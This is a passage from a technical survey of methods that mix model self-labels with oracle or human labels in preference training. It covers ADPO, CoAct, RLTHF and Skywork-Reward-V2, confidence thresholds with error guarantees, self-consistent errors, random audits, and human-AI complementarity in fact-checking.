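Confident pairs therefore stay in the training set with an unchecked self-label. The paper's formula reverses the two cases, but the surrounding text describes the rule above, and the results fit it. When Ji and colleagues raised the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8, the number of oracle labels grew from 16,000 to 43,000, which makes sense only if the oracle labels the pairs below the threshold.

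They trained Zephyr-7B on about 62,000 pairs from an existing dataset and used its labels as the oracle. Their main threshold, 1.5, corresponds to 82% confidence, far below the 99% that Park and colleagues needed in robotics. The table compares thresholds on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, on GSM8K, and on the average of six benchmarks, including these two.

| Training | Confidence needed | Oracle labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six |
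|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 0 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 57.3 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma$ = 1.0 | 73% | 16,000 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 58.1 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma$ = 1.3 | 79% | 24,000 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 58.6 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma$ = 1.5 | 82% | 32,000 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 59.0 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma$ = 1.8 | 86% | 43,000 | 43.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 |
| Confident pairs dropped, $\Gamma$ = 1.0 | 73% | 40,000 | 41.6 | 28.7 | 58.4 |
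| DPO on oracle labels only | – | 62,000 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 58.7 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that ADPO outperforms ordinary DPO with about half the labels. ADPO's average score is higher, but the gain comes from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, DPO averages 62.0 and ADPO averages 61.7 with its main threshold. Ordinary DPO also came close to its final score with far fewer than 62,000 labels, averaging 58.6 after 35,700.

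As the threshold fell and self-labels replaced oracle labels, the model's TruthfulQA score rose steadily while its GSM8K score dropped. With 16,000 oracle labels, it solved fewer math problems than before preference training. Choosing a threshold by the average benchmark score would hide this tradeoff.

Keeping the confident pairs raised the average. Ji and colleagues also tried dropping them, using three thresholds, and the best average was 58.5 with 43,000 oracle labels. ADPO, which keeps them, scored half a point more with 32,000 labels, but this gain again came from TruthfulQA.

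At a threshold of 1.0, ADPO used 16,000 oracle labels when it trained on confident pairs and 40,000 when it dropped them. This is probably because self-labelling makes the model more confident. A self-label always agrees with the model's current ranking, so training on it widens the gap between the two responses and makes similar pairs in later batches more likely to clear the threshold. Part of the reduction in oracle labels may therefore come from the model becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

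The same feedback changes the effect of a fixed threshold during training. All gaps start at zero, so the oracle labels the first batches in full. As training widens the gaps, the model labels a larger share of the data itself. A gap of 1.5 may be less reliable late in training than near the start, and ADPO does not check for this.

Ji and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of oracle queries, but for a simpler method that assumes linear rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the limit is $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer and $\Delta$ is the smallest reward gap between the best answer to a prompt and any worse one. The limit does not grow with the number of prompts. The simpler method measures how unfamiliar a pair is, much as ActiveDPO does, and learns nothing from the pairs it doesn't query. The proof therefore doesn't cover the gap threshold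 or the self-labels, and Ji and colleagues leave the analysis of ADPO to future work.

### Dividing the pool three ways

ADPO has no fixed oracle budget, because the oracle labels every pair below the threshold. CoAct can send only 300 pairs per round to the oracle, which may not cover all the doubtful ones. It leaves the remaining doubtful pairs out of that round's training, so they get neither an oracle label nor a self-label.

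An invented example with 1,000 pairs, divided into four groups by confidence, shows how much each choice matters. The last column shows what would happen if a method accepted all self-labels from the top group down to that row.

| Confidence | Pairs | Self-labels wrong | Errors | Errors if accepted down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 300 | 4% | 12 | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| High | 250 | 15% | 37.5 | 49.5 of 550 (9%) |
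| Medium | 250 | 35% | 87.5 | 137 of 800 (17%) |
| Low | 200 | 60% | 120 | 257 of 1,000 (26%) |

Labels in the low-confidence group are less accurate than random guessing. This can happen with voting when a common misreading gets more votes than the rare correct answer.

With 300 labels from an oracle that never errs, a random choice covers 30% of the pool and removes about 30% of the errors, or 77 of the 257. If the oracle instead labels the pairs with the lowest model confidence, it checks all 200 in the low group, which removes 120 errors, and 100 in the medium group, which removes another 35. That leaves 102 errors, about half of them among the 150 unchecked medium pairs. Dropping those pairs leaves about 50 errors in 850 pairs.

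| Use of the 300 oracle labels | Pairs in training | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident pairs | 1,000 | 245 | 25% |
| Random pairs | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Least confident pairs | 1,000 | 102 | 10% |
| Least confident pairs, unchecked medium pairs dropped | 850 | 50 | 6% |
| 150 least confident and 150 random confident pairs, other doubtful pairs dropped | 700 | 36 | 5% |

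A rule that favours large gaps would send the oracle the pairs the model is most confident about, which corrects only 12 labels. This does almost nothing to clean the training set, but it could still be a reasonable way to teach the model if those 12 mistakes matter more than all the others.

Dropping the 150 unchecked medium pairs removes about 52 wrong labels, but it also removes about 98 correct ones, a loss that the error rate doesn't measure. These pairs come from problems on which the model is unsure, so dropping them shifts the training set towards what the model can already do, much as the easy class crowded out the others in the simulation by Kozal and Woźniak.

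The last row of the table follows CoAct's half-and-half budget but chooses the confident pairs at random. Only 150 of the 450 doubtful pairs get an oracle label, and the other 300 are dropped. Checking 150 confident pairs catches about 14 errors. Compared with spending the whole budget on doubtful pairs, this split yields 150 fewer training pairs but avoids about 14 wrong labels. Splitting the budget is worthwhile only if the method finds mistakes among the confident pairs much better than random selection does. CoAct looks for them with a nearest-neighbour search.

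### Setting the threshold

Xu and colleagues tested different thresholds with Llama3-8B and measured accuracy after the fourth round. Accuracy was highest at thresholds of 4/8 to 5/8 and fell on either side. They used 4/8 for the two math sets and 5/8 for physics.

Below that range, the method accepts labels supported by little evidence. At 2/8, an answer won with only two matching attempts because the other attempts were scattered among different answers. In the invented example, lowering the threshold to include the medium group would add 250 self-labelled pairs, 35% of them with wrong labels. A low threshold also lets in more wrong labels from the new problems CoAct generates.

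A high threshold leaves too little to train on. The oracle budget is fixed, so the pairs that no longer qualify for a self-label mostly drop out of training. The model also learns less from the pairs that remain, because at 7/8 it already solves the problem almost every time or makes the same mistake almost every time. A strict threshold suits an accurate model with a large pool, while a weak model may have very few pairs above the threshold.

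Even the best range contains some dubious labels. With a score of 4/8, the other four attempts may also agree with each other, which ties the vote and makes the choice between the two answers arbitrary. A score of 5/8 rules out a tie. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs tuning for each dataset, which itself requires labelled data. On MATH, they held out 800 problems with known answers for choosing settings and checkpoints, more than the number of oracle labels in two rounds.

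### Calibration

To divide the pool well, we only need the model's confidence to rank the pairs correctly, with riskier labels lower down. To estimate how many errors a threshold lets through, we also need the confidence to be calibrated, so that 80% of the labels with 80% confidence are right. Confidence scores can rank labels perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, if a model reports 99% confidence for its best labels and 95% for its next best, but is right 90% and 70% of the time, the ranking is correct and the scores are useless for estimating error rates.

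A consistency score is a share of votes, so a score of 5/8 doesn't imply that 62.5% of such labels are right. The reward gap in ADPO does convert into a probability, but training on self-labels inflates the gap. In both cases, the remedy is to have the oracle label a sample, group the sample by score and count the errors in each group.

The sample has to be random within each group. The oracle labels that a combined method already collects can't serve as this sample, because the method chose those pairs for looking suspicious. Most of the confident pairs that CoAct flagged in round four were wrong, so judging its self-labels by those pairs would make them look worthless. Part of the budget therefore has to be set aside for checking a random sample of the accepted pairs, even though this will mostly confirm labels that were already right.

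### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A sample only estimates the error rate, so a guarantee has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the oracle checks 100 random pairs from those above a threshold and finds four errors. The observed error rate is 4%, but the binomial distribution gives an upper limit of 8.9% at 95% confidence. With 16 errors in 400 pairs, the observed rate is still 4%, but the upper limit falls to about 6.0%. A sample of 100 would use a third of CoAct's budget of 300 labels per round.

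Each test of a threshold has a small chance of passing one that is too lenient, and these chances add up when many thresholds are tested on the same sample. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), which uses language models to judge pairs of answers, addresses this by starting with the strictest threshold and working down. It computes an upper limit on the error rate at each step, stops the first time that limit exceeds the target, and uses the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance and the procedure stops at the first failure, the chance of ending with a threshold that is too lenient stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

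The method guarantees that, with high probability, the verdicts it accepts match human preferences at least as often as the target requires. If a model's confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger and more expensive model, which has its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict. A combined labelling scheme would send those pairs to the oracle.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, guarantee the error rate of the whole finished dataset instead. A model labels the items with low uncertainty and an expert labels the others. If $U_i$ is the uncertainty of item $i$ out of $n$, and the expert's labels count as correct, a cut-off $u$ gives an overall error rate of

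$$L(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{U_i \le u\}\;\mathbf{1}\{\text{self-label } i \text{ is wrong}\}$$

The method estimates $L(u)$ from randomly chosen expert labels, puts an upper limit on it for each cut-off $u$, and raises the cut-off only while that limit stays within the target. Raising $u$ can only add errors, so $L(u)$ crosses the target at most once. The method can exceed the target only if the upper limit is too low at that crossing, so it can check every cut-off without correcting for multiple tests.

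In the invented pool of 1,000 pairs, a target error rate of 5% would require the oracle to label all 450 pairs in the low and medium groups. That leaves 49.5 errors, just within the target. In practice, the oracle would have to label more pairs, because the upper limit lies above the true error rate. CoAct drops doubtful pairs and reaches a similar error rate with 300 labels, but it leaves a smaller training set and offers no guarantee.

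Both guarantees hold even if the model is poorly calibrated, but with a poor confidence score the method accepts fewer self-labels and needs more labels from the oracle. Jung and colleagues assume that the labelled sample and the later pairs are independent draws from the same source. Retraining the model between rounds breaks this assumption, since the new model writes different answers and has different confidence scores, so the threshold needs a fresh sample every round. Candès and colleagues avoid the assumption for a single pool by treating the dataset as fixed and taking all the randomness from the choice of items to check. The next round's pool is a new dataset and still needs its own sample.

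Both methods also measure errors against the oracle's labels. On pairs where people disagree, the guarantee covers agreement with the people who supplied the labels, but not how reliable those people are on hard pairs. Limiting the average error rate doesn't limit each kind of error. A pool with 5% wrong labels meets a 5% target even if all the errors come from one misreading that the model repeats with full confidence.

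## Finding wrong labels that the model is sure of

A rule that accepts labels above a confidence threshold also accepts the model's confident mistakes. Suppose a model calculates two successive 20% discounts as 40% off instead of 36% in seven out of eight attempts. The wrong answer gets a consistency score of 7/8, higher than many correct answers, so raising the threshold would remove those correct answers first. Finding such errors requires evidence beyond the model's repeated answers, such as a second model or labels that people have already checked.

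### Why detectors miss self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are and how well existing methods catch them. They asked models short factual questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more responses to the same question. If all 15 meant the same as the original answer, they called the error self-consistent. Otherwise, they called it inconsistent. This is much stricter than CoAct's threshold of four or five votes out of eight, so many of the wrong labels that pass CoAct's threshold would count as inconsistent here.

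Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but its answers all agree in a greater share of them. If that pattern holds for preference data, a confidence threshold will catch a smaller share of the errors as the labelling model improves. However, the evidence comes from questions with short answers, and long math solutions give a model more chances to vary.

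Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector. The first uses the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The second asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true". The third, semantic entropy, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The fourth is a probe, a small network trained to recognize errors from the model's activations.

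The table shows the results for Llama3.1-8B as AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
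| Asking the model | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost entirely because of how those errors are defined. They have the lowest possible spread, so semantic entropy can only rate a right answer as equally or more likely to be wrong. The other rows are more informative. Even with direct access to the model's activations, the probe lost 13 to 14 points on self-consistent errors, and more on a dataset it had not trained on.

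Adding a second model helped because models tend to make different confident mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama3.1-70B is five times larger, so part of that difference may be that it answers more questions correctly. Size doesn't explain all of the benefit, though, because a smaller second model also helped. When Tan and colleagues checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on Llama3.2-3B did slightly worse than a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself (0.813 against 0.825), but combining the two gave 0.845. With Llama3.1-70B as the second model, the combination reached 0.879, with nearly all the weight on the second model's probe.

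This cross-model probe needs only one pass of the answer through the second model, so it takes little enough compute to run on every confident self-label. It also needs training examples whose correctness is known, which the oracle would have to supply in a combined method.

### Distance from problems the model gets right

CoAct looks for confident mistakes with the labelling model's own activations. Xu and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a model makes such mistakes on problems unlike those it solves correctly. The procedure has four steps:

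1. Take the pairs that the oracle checked in the previous round and keep those whose self-label it confirmed. Their prompts form the reference set.
2. Run each reference prompt through the model, record the activations in the next-to-last layer, and scale the resulting list of numbers to length one.
3. Do the same for every confident prompt in the current round, and measure its distance to the closest reference prompt.
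4. Send the 150 prompts with the largest distances to the oracle, together with their answers.

With $\phi(x)$ for the activations and $Z$ for the scaled reference set, the distance is

$$r(x) = \min_{z \in Z}\left\lVert \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert} - z \right\rVert$$

For unit vectors, this distance equals $\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity. A prompt whose closest reference has a similarity of 0.92 gets a distance of 0.4. One whose closest reference has a similarity of 0.5 gets a distance of 1, so it goes to the oracle first.

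Xu and colleagues call this a k-nearest-neighbour method, but the formula uses only the nearest neighbour, so one reference prompt is enough to make a group of similar problems look safe. If the formula used the tenth-nearest neighbour, a problem would need a cluster of confirmed problems nearby to look safe. The paper also doesn't explain what happens in the first round, when there is no earlier round to supply a reference set.

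The reference set is small, with at most 300 prompts, and half of the candidates come from the pairs the model was least sure of. Pairs with eight votes out of eight enter only if the method has already flagged them as suspicious. An easy type of problem that the oracle has never checked may therefore look as distant as a difficult one.

A more basic limitation is that the distance depends only on the prompt. The problem with two discounts looks like any other shopping problem, so its nearest confirmed neighbour is probably close, and the method would leave the wrong label unchecked. The distance is better for finding unfamiliar topics than for finding familiar-looking problems that are easy to get wrong.

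### What CoAct's error rates measure

Xu and colleagues compared ways of choosing confident pairs for the oracle, using Llama3-8B in the fourth round. The table gives the share of selected pairs that the oracle found incorrect.

| Selection among confident pairs | GSM8K | MATH | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the reference set | 82.56% | 87.32% | 84.17% |
| Least consistent | 70.42% | 74.23% | 72.56% |

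Random selection found substantially fewer errors, but Xu and colleagues don't state the number, which would have helped estimate how many of the confident labels are wrong overall. Picking the least consistent pairs requires nothing extra, but the distance measure found about 18 more errors than that method among 150 pairs on GSM8K.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the oracle's overall agreement with Llama3-8B's labels in the same round, which was 81.12% on GSM8K, 82.37% on MATH and 90.18% on physics. If we assume that "incorrect" means the oracle would reverse the label, and that the agreement rates cover the pairs in the training set, we can calculate how many errors remain among the pairs that the distance measure did not flag.

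| | GSM8K | MATH | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the training set | 1,034 | 971 | 1,415 |
| Labels the oracle disagreed with | 195 | 171 | 139 |
| Incorrect among the 150 flagged pairs | 124 | 131 | 126 |
| Remaining errors among all other pairs | 71 | 40 | 13 |

The other pairs include the 150 that the model was least sure of. On physics, at most 13 of those 150 could have wrong labels, so the model's least certain labels would have to be more than 90% accurate. Yet 84% of the flagged confident labels were wrong, and Llama3-8B solved only about 14% of the physics test problems before that round. Measuring agreement over the round's original problems doesn't resolve this discrepancy. Each physics round draws 500 of them, which would leave only 49 disagreements in total, fewer than among the flagged pairs alone.

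The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. The oracle is prompted to judge whether each answer is correct and, separately, which one is better. If both are wrong, it picks the one with better reasoning. It can therefore mark the chosen answer wrong and still rank it above the rejected one. If the 82.56% counts wrong chosen answers and the 81.12% counts agreement on the order, both can be true. Xu and colleagues don't define the error rate precisely enough to confirm this.

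On this reading, the check corrects far fewer labels than its error rate suggests. Having an oracle reverse a pair helps only when the rejected answer is right. If both answers are wrong, a method aimed mainly at correctness might do better to drop the pair. The reference set can also include pairs with two wrong answers, because a pair can count as "confirmed" if the oracle agrees with its order.

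The effect of the check on the trained model is also unknown. Xu and colleagues tested the method without self-labels and without newly written problems, but not with the 150 confident pairs chosen at random.

### Labels that a reward model rejects

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for suspicious labels instead of unfamiliar prompts. They took two existing sets of answer pairs, HH-RLHF (conversations) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts), and had GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini label them, rather than the model being trained. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to score the same pairs.

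It may seem odd that a model could disagree with labels it has just learned from. The reason is that a reward model has to fit all the pairs with one scoring rule, and it can't satisfy every label if some contradict the general pattern. Suppose that 100 pairs differ in the same way, with one polite answer and one rude one, and that the labeller prefers the polite answer in 90 of them. If the reward model sees nothing else that separates the pairs, it gives them all the same gap $m$ between polite and rude. Training minimizes

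$$-90\log\sigma(m) - 10\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.9$, or $m = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The 90 pairs in the majority get a reward margin of +2.2. The other ten get −2.2, so the reward model rejects labels that were in its own training set.

A margin near zero may instead mean that the reward model found no strong feature that separates the two answers, as with two summaries that differ only in wording. Training must also stop before the model memorizes individual pairs, because a model that memorized all 100 labels would give each a positive margin. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained for two passes over the data and chose the version that performed best on held-out pairs.

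Next, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues sorted the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest and plotted the margins. The curve drops steeply, flattens out at a bend called the elbow, and drops steeply again after a second bend called the knee. Labels before the elbow are mostly right, and accuracy falls towards the far end of the curve. Both bends can be located from changes in the slope, without human labels, but the researchers treat them only as rough boundaries.

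The elbow also determines which labels the method flips automatically. If the elbow is at a margin of +2, the reflection point is where the curve reaches −2. The method flips labels beyond that point because the reward model is at least as confident that they are wrong as it is that labels at the elbow are right. Human annotation starts at the reflection point, where labels are still doubtful but the case for flipping them is weaker.

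Each round uses a random quarter of the data. People label 4% of that quarter, which for HH-RLHF is about 1,600 pairs, more than five times CoAct's budget. A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the pairs that seem reliable from the curve, and it produces a new curve and a new set of suspicious pairs.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that human labels help most where accuracy is lowest, and that checking the middle of the curve, where they expect accuracy just above 50%, would be inefficient. Their use of flipping weakens this argument. If only 20% of the labels in a region are right, flipping all of them leaves 20% wrong, so each human check removes 0.2 errors on average. If half are right, flipping doesn't help, and each check removes 0.5 errors on average. Human checks are therefore most useful where accuracy is close to 50%, as long as the two answers differ enough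 for the label to matter.

### When the common pattern is wrong

The reward-margin curve exposes labels that depart from the labeller's usual pattern. In the example with 100 pairs, if the labeller has the rule backwards and prefers the rude answer in 90 of them, the same calculation gives the ten correct labels a margin of −2.2. If the reflection point is above −2.2, the method flips these labels to match the 90 wrong ones. This is the dataset-level equivalent of a self-consistent error, and the reward model strengthens it.

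RLTHF's one safeguard is a check before the first round, in which people review a small sample of pairs from the high-margin end of the curve, less than 0.1% of the data. If they often disagree with the labels, the user rewrites the instructions to the labelling model. For HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 pairs, the sample is at most about 160. That is enough to reveal a labelling model that has the whole task backwards. But an error affecting 1% of the high-margin labels would appear only once or twice in the sample, too rarely to prompt a rewrite. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found no serious misalignment in their experiments, so they never had to use the safeguard.

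In the ablation on HH-RLHF, five rounds without any human labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels on the suspicious pairs, but without giving those labels extra weight or excluding pairs near the knee, it reached 75.8%. The full method, which does both, reached 87.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on how the next reward model used the human labels, not just on which pairs people labelled.

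The reference labels are also a problem. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues considered the original human labels too noisy, so they trained a reward model on them and flipped every label to which the model gave a negative margin. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the altered labels as the "human" ones in all their experiments, both to simulate annotators and to measure accuracy.

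Training on the flipped labels gave better models than training on the original ones, with win rates of 55.7% against 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% against 59.4% on TL;DR, which supports the flipping. But the flipping also favours RLTHF, because the method assumes that a label is probably wrong if a reward model rejects it, and the answer key was built on the same assumption. Flipping also removes many of the disagreements between people, which helps explain how accuracy could approach 90% on a dataset whose annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time. The experiments show that the curve can recover a consistent set of preferences, but how well it finds errors by the standard of actual annotators remains untested.

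### Searching near known mistakes

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from mistakes that people have already confirmed. The aim was to clean up 40 million public preference pairs, most with text written by language models, and to train reward models on the result. As in RLTHF, the labels didn't come from the model being trained.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. It used two sets of labels. People verified the gold set, and language models labelled the much larger silver set. In each round, a reward model trained on the silver set and then took a test on the gold set. For each gold pair, let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the human label. The method then retrieves $k$ similar pairs from the unverified pool:

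$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, by any margin, brings in eight new pairs. A correct prediction brings in four at a confidence of 0.55 and one at 0.95. The search therefore concentrates on areas where the model is known to be wrong or unsure, but still covers the rest.

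Language models first describe each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, which qualities the user probably wants, and how an annotator should decide. The search for similar pairs compares both the prompt and this description, so two requests about different subjects can count as similar if, for example, the choice in both depends on factual accuracy. CoAct's distance doesn't include comparable information about what makes an answer good.

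Several language models then label the retrieved pairs. Their instructions include up to eight similar pairs from the gold set, with their human labels. Each model labels a pair several times, with the two answers in random order, and the method combines the votes within each model and then across models. The human-labelled examples may correct an error that the models share, which repeated voting alone can't do.

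Liu and colleagues tested this by having language models relabel the gold pairs. Without human guidance, the models' labels matched the human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance, agreement rose to 87% and 77%, and adding retrieved examples raised it to 93% and 84%. These figures may be somewhat inflated, since the examples and the test pairs came from the same gold set and near-duplicates would make the task easier.

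The effect on reward models was smaller. In a test limited to the first round, labels from language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and retrieval added another 0.9 points. Human labelling produced the largest gain, 2.3 points over the starting model.

The method can search only near mistakes that the reward model makes on the gold set. If that set contains no problem with two successive discounts, the model can't fail on one there, so nothing directs the search towards similar pairs. A single such example can bring in up to eight others per round.

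### Accepting pairs when two models agree

The second stage scaled the process up to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. For each pair, the best reward model from the first stage compared its own ranking with the existing label. If the two agreed, the label stayed without another check. If they disagreed, language models relabelled the pair using retrieved gold examples.

The reward model agrees with an existing label if it gives that label a probability above 0.5. Park and colleagues used much stricter thresholds of 0.99 or more in robotics, but they applied them to a model's own labels. Here the existing label comes from a second source, and a label that two sources agree on is more reliable than a label from one source if their errors are independent.

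That condition is doubtful for these data. Language models supplied most of the public labels, and the reward model was trained on labels from other language models. The public labels and the reward model could therefore share a bias towards long or neatly formatted answers. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the confident errors of two models on factual questions, but models' biases about style may overlap much more.

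To guard against this, Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on human-verified pairs alone. A label passed their filter only if it agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. About five million pairs passed without any new labels. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and with 92% of those it reversed.

The kept labels are the most similar to confident self-labels, because they entered the training set based on agreement between models. Humans still judged about one in seven of them wrong, though some of that disagreement must come from pairs on which people disagree with each other. Humans agreed with the reversed labels more often, so in this case the filter was more reliable at rejecting labels than at accepting them.

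### Random audits of confident labels

In a random audit, the oracle checks confident pairs drawn at random. This can catch mistakes that the targeted methods miss, such as the one with the two discounts. CoAct can miss it because the problem looks familiar, which makes its distance small. RLTHF can miss it if the labeller makes the mistake every time, because the reward model then learns it as the normal pattern. Skywork's search needs an example in the gold set first. A random audit finds the mistake in proportion to how common it is, regardless of why the model is confident.

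A random sample is also the only one of these checks that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Liu and colleagues checked the descriptions of their pairs on a random sample of 500 items and found that the task category was right for 96.2% and the objectivity label for 87.4%. Users can judge from these figures how far to trust the descriptions, but not the preference labels.

The drawback of random checks is that most of them only confirm correct labels. Targeting can find far more wrong labels for the same number of checks, even if the best figures reported for it overstate how many labels it corrects.

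A project can combine the two by choosing pairs with different but known probabilities. Suppose pair $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of going to the oracle. The error rate among $N$ confident pairs can then be estimated as

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{checked}} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{label } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\pi_i}$$

Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes each error count for the unchecked pairs that it represents. Take 1,000 confident pairs, 200 of which look suspicious. The oracle checks each suspicious pair with a probability of 1/2 and each of the others with a probability of 1/16, which comes to about 150 checks. If it finds 40 errors in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimate is

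$$\frac{40 \times 2 + 2 \times 16}{1000} = 11.2\%$$

The unadjusted share, 42 errors in 150 checks, would be 28%. The adjusted estimate is less precise than the formula may make it seem, since one more error in the second group would raise it by 1.6 percentage points. It also requires every pair to have some chance of selection. Sending exactly the 150 most distant pairs to the oracle, as CoAct does, leaves the other pairs with no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that.

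Random audits can find types of mistake that no targeted rule covers, but they can also miss rare ones. If one misreading accounts for 1% of the confident labels, a sample of 150 has a 22% chance of missing it entirely. A 95% chance of finding at least one case requires about 300 checks, which is CoAct's whole budget for a round. Once one case is found, adding it to a human-verified set and searching for similar pairs, as Liu and colleagues do, would be a more efficient way to find the others than further random checks.

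## How reliable the human check is on the hard samples

Most of the calculations so far assume an oracle that never errs. Human checkers make mistakes, and a combined method gives them the samples that are hardest for the model, which may be hard for people too.

### When sending samples to people helps

Suppose a method sends a share $q$ of its samples to people and keeps the model's labels on the rest. Let $h$ be people's accuracy on the samples they receive, and $a$ the model's accuracy on those same samples. Compared with using the model's labels throughout, accuracy changes by

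$$\Delta = q\,(h - a)$$

The formula doesn't include accuracy on the other samples. People can be less accurate than the model overall and still improve the labels, as long as they are more accurate on the samples they receive. If they are less accurate on those samples, each one sent to them makes the labels worse on average.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this condition on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

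The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. This score measures consistency, and it can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

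The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, to rate the sentences without AI help. Each sentence received about five ratings, which the researchers combined by majority vote. Because people rated every sentence, the researchers could compare them with the AI at any level of confidence. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Rater | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with AI confidence of 0.62 or less | Other 1,638 |
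|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.4% |

The sentences that gave the AI trouble were harder for people as well, but people's accuracy fell by only 11 points while the AI's fell by 32. Using human ratings for the 280 doubtful sentences corrected about 30 more than it spoiled, which raised total accuracy by 1.6 points. (The study's appendix puts the human majority at 84.7% overall instead of 80.6%, which is still below the AI.)

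Jain and colleagues picked the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same 1,918 sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the whole effect is unlikely to come from a lucky choice. A fairer test would set the threshold on one sample and measure accuracy on another.

Raters evidently tend to get the same sentences wrong, which limits how much adding more raters helps. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time on average. If raters made their mistakes independently, the majority of five would be right about 90% of the time, well above either figure for the actual majority.

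### Why the AI's verdict can mislead a checker

The researchers then tested whether nine kinds of AI assistance helped people rate the 280 doubtful sentences. Each kind was tested on a separate group of about 72 raters, and a tenth group of similar size had no assistance. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings for three of the ten groups, split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

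| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

Raters who work alone can catch the AI's mistakes because they reach their own verdicts. Once they see the AI's verdict and reasons, they may adopt both and miss the mistake. This over-reliance does the most damage on sentences like these, where the AI is only 60.5% accurate. If raters had copied every verdict, their accuracy would have dropped to the same level, and sending them the sentences would have achieved nothing.

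If we assume that a rater either adopts the AI's verdict or ignores it, the figures imply that raters adopted about half of the correct verdicts and a quarter of the wrong ones. The raters could therefore tell correct verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to do significantly better than they did working alone.

Showing raters only the AI's verdict did not cause a statistically significant drop in their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score did, even though the score was never above 62% on these sentences and raters had read several warnings that the AI could be mistaken. In another experiment, a bonus of an hour's pay for high accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the AI.

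Quoted evidence gives raters facts and leaves the conclusion to them. It was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy ($p = 0.023$). But there were nine comparisons, and if they were independent and no form of assistance had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about one in five. Jain and colleagues also showed one group of raters two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they scored 64.9%, perhaps because they ignored the long texts.

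### Practice changes which help is useful

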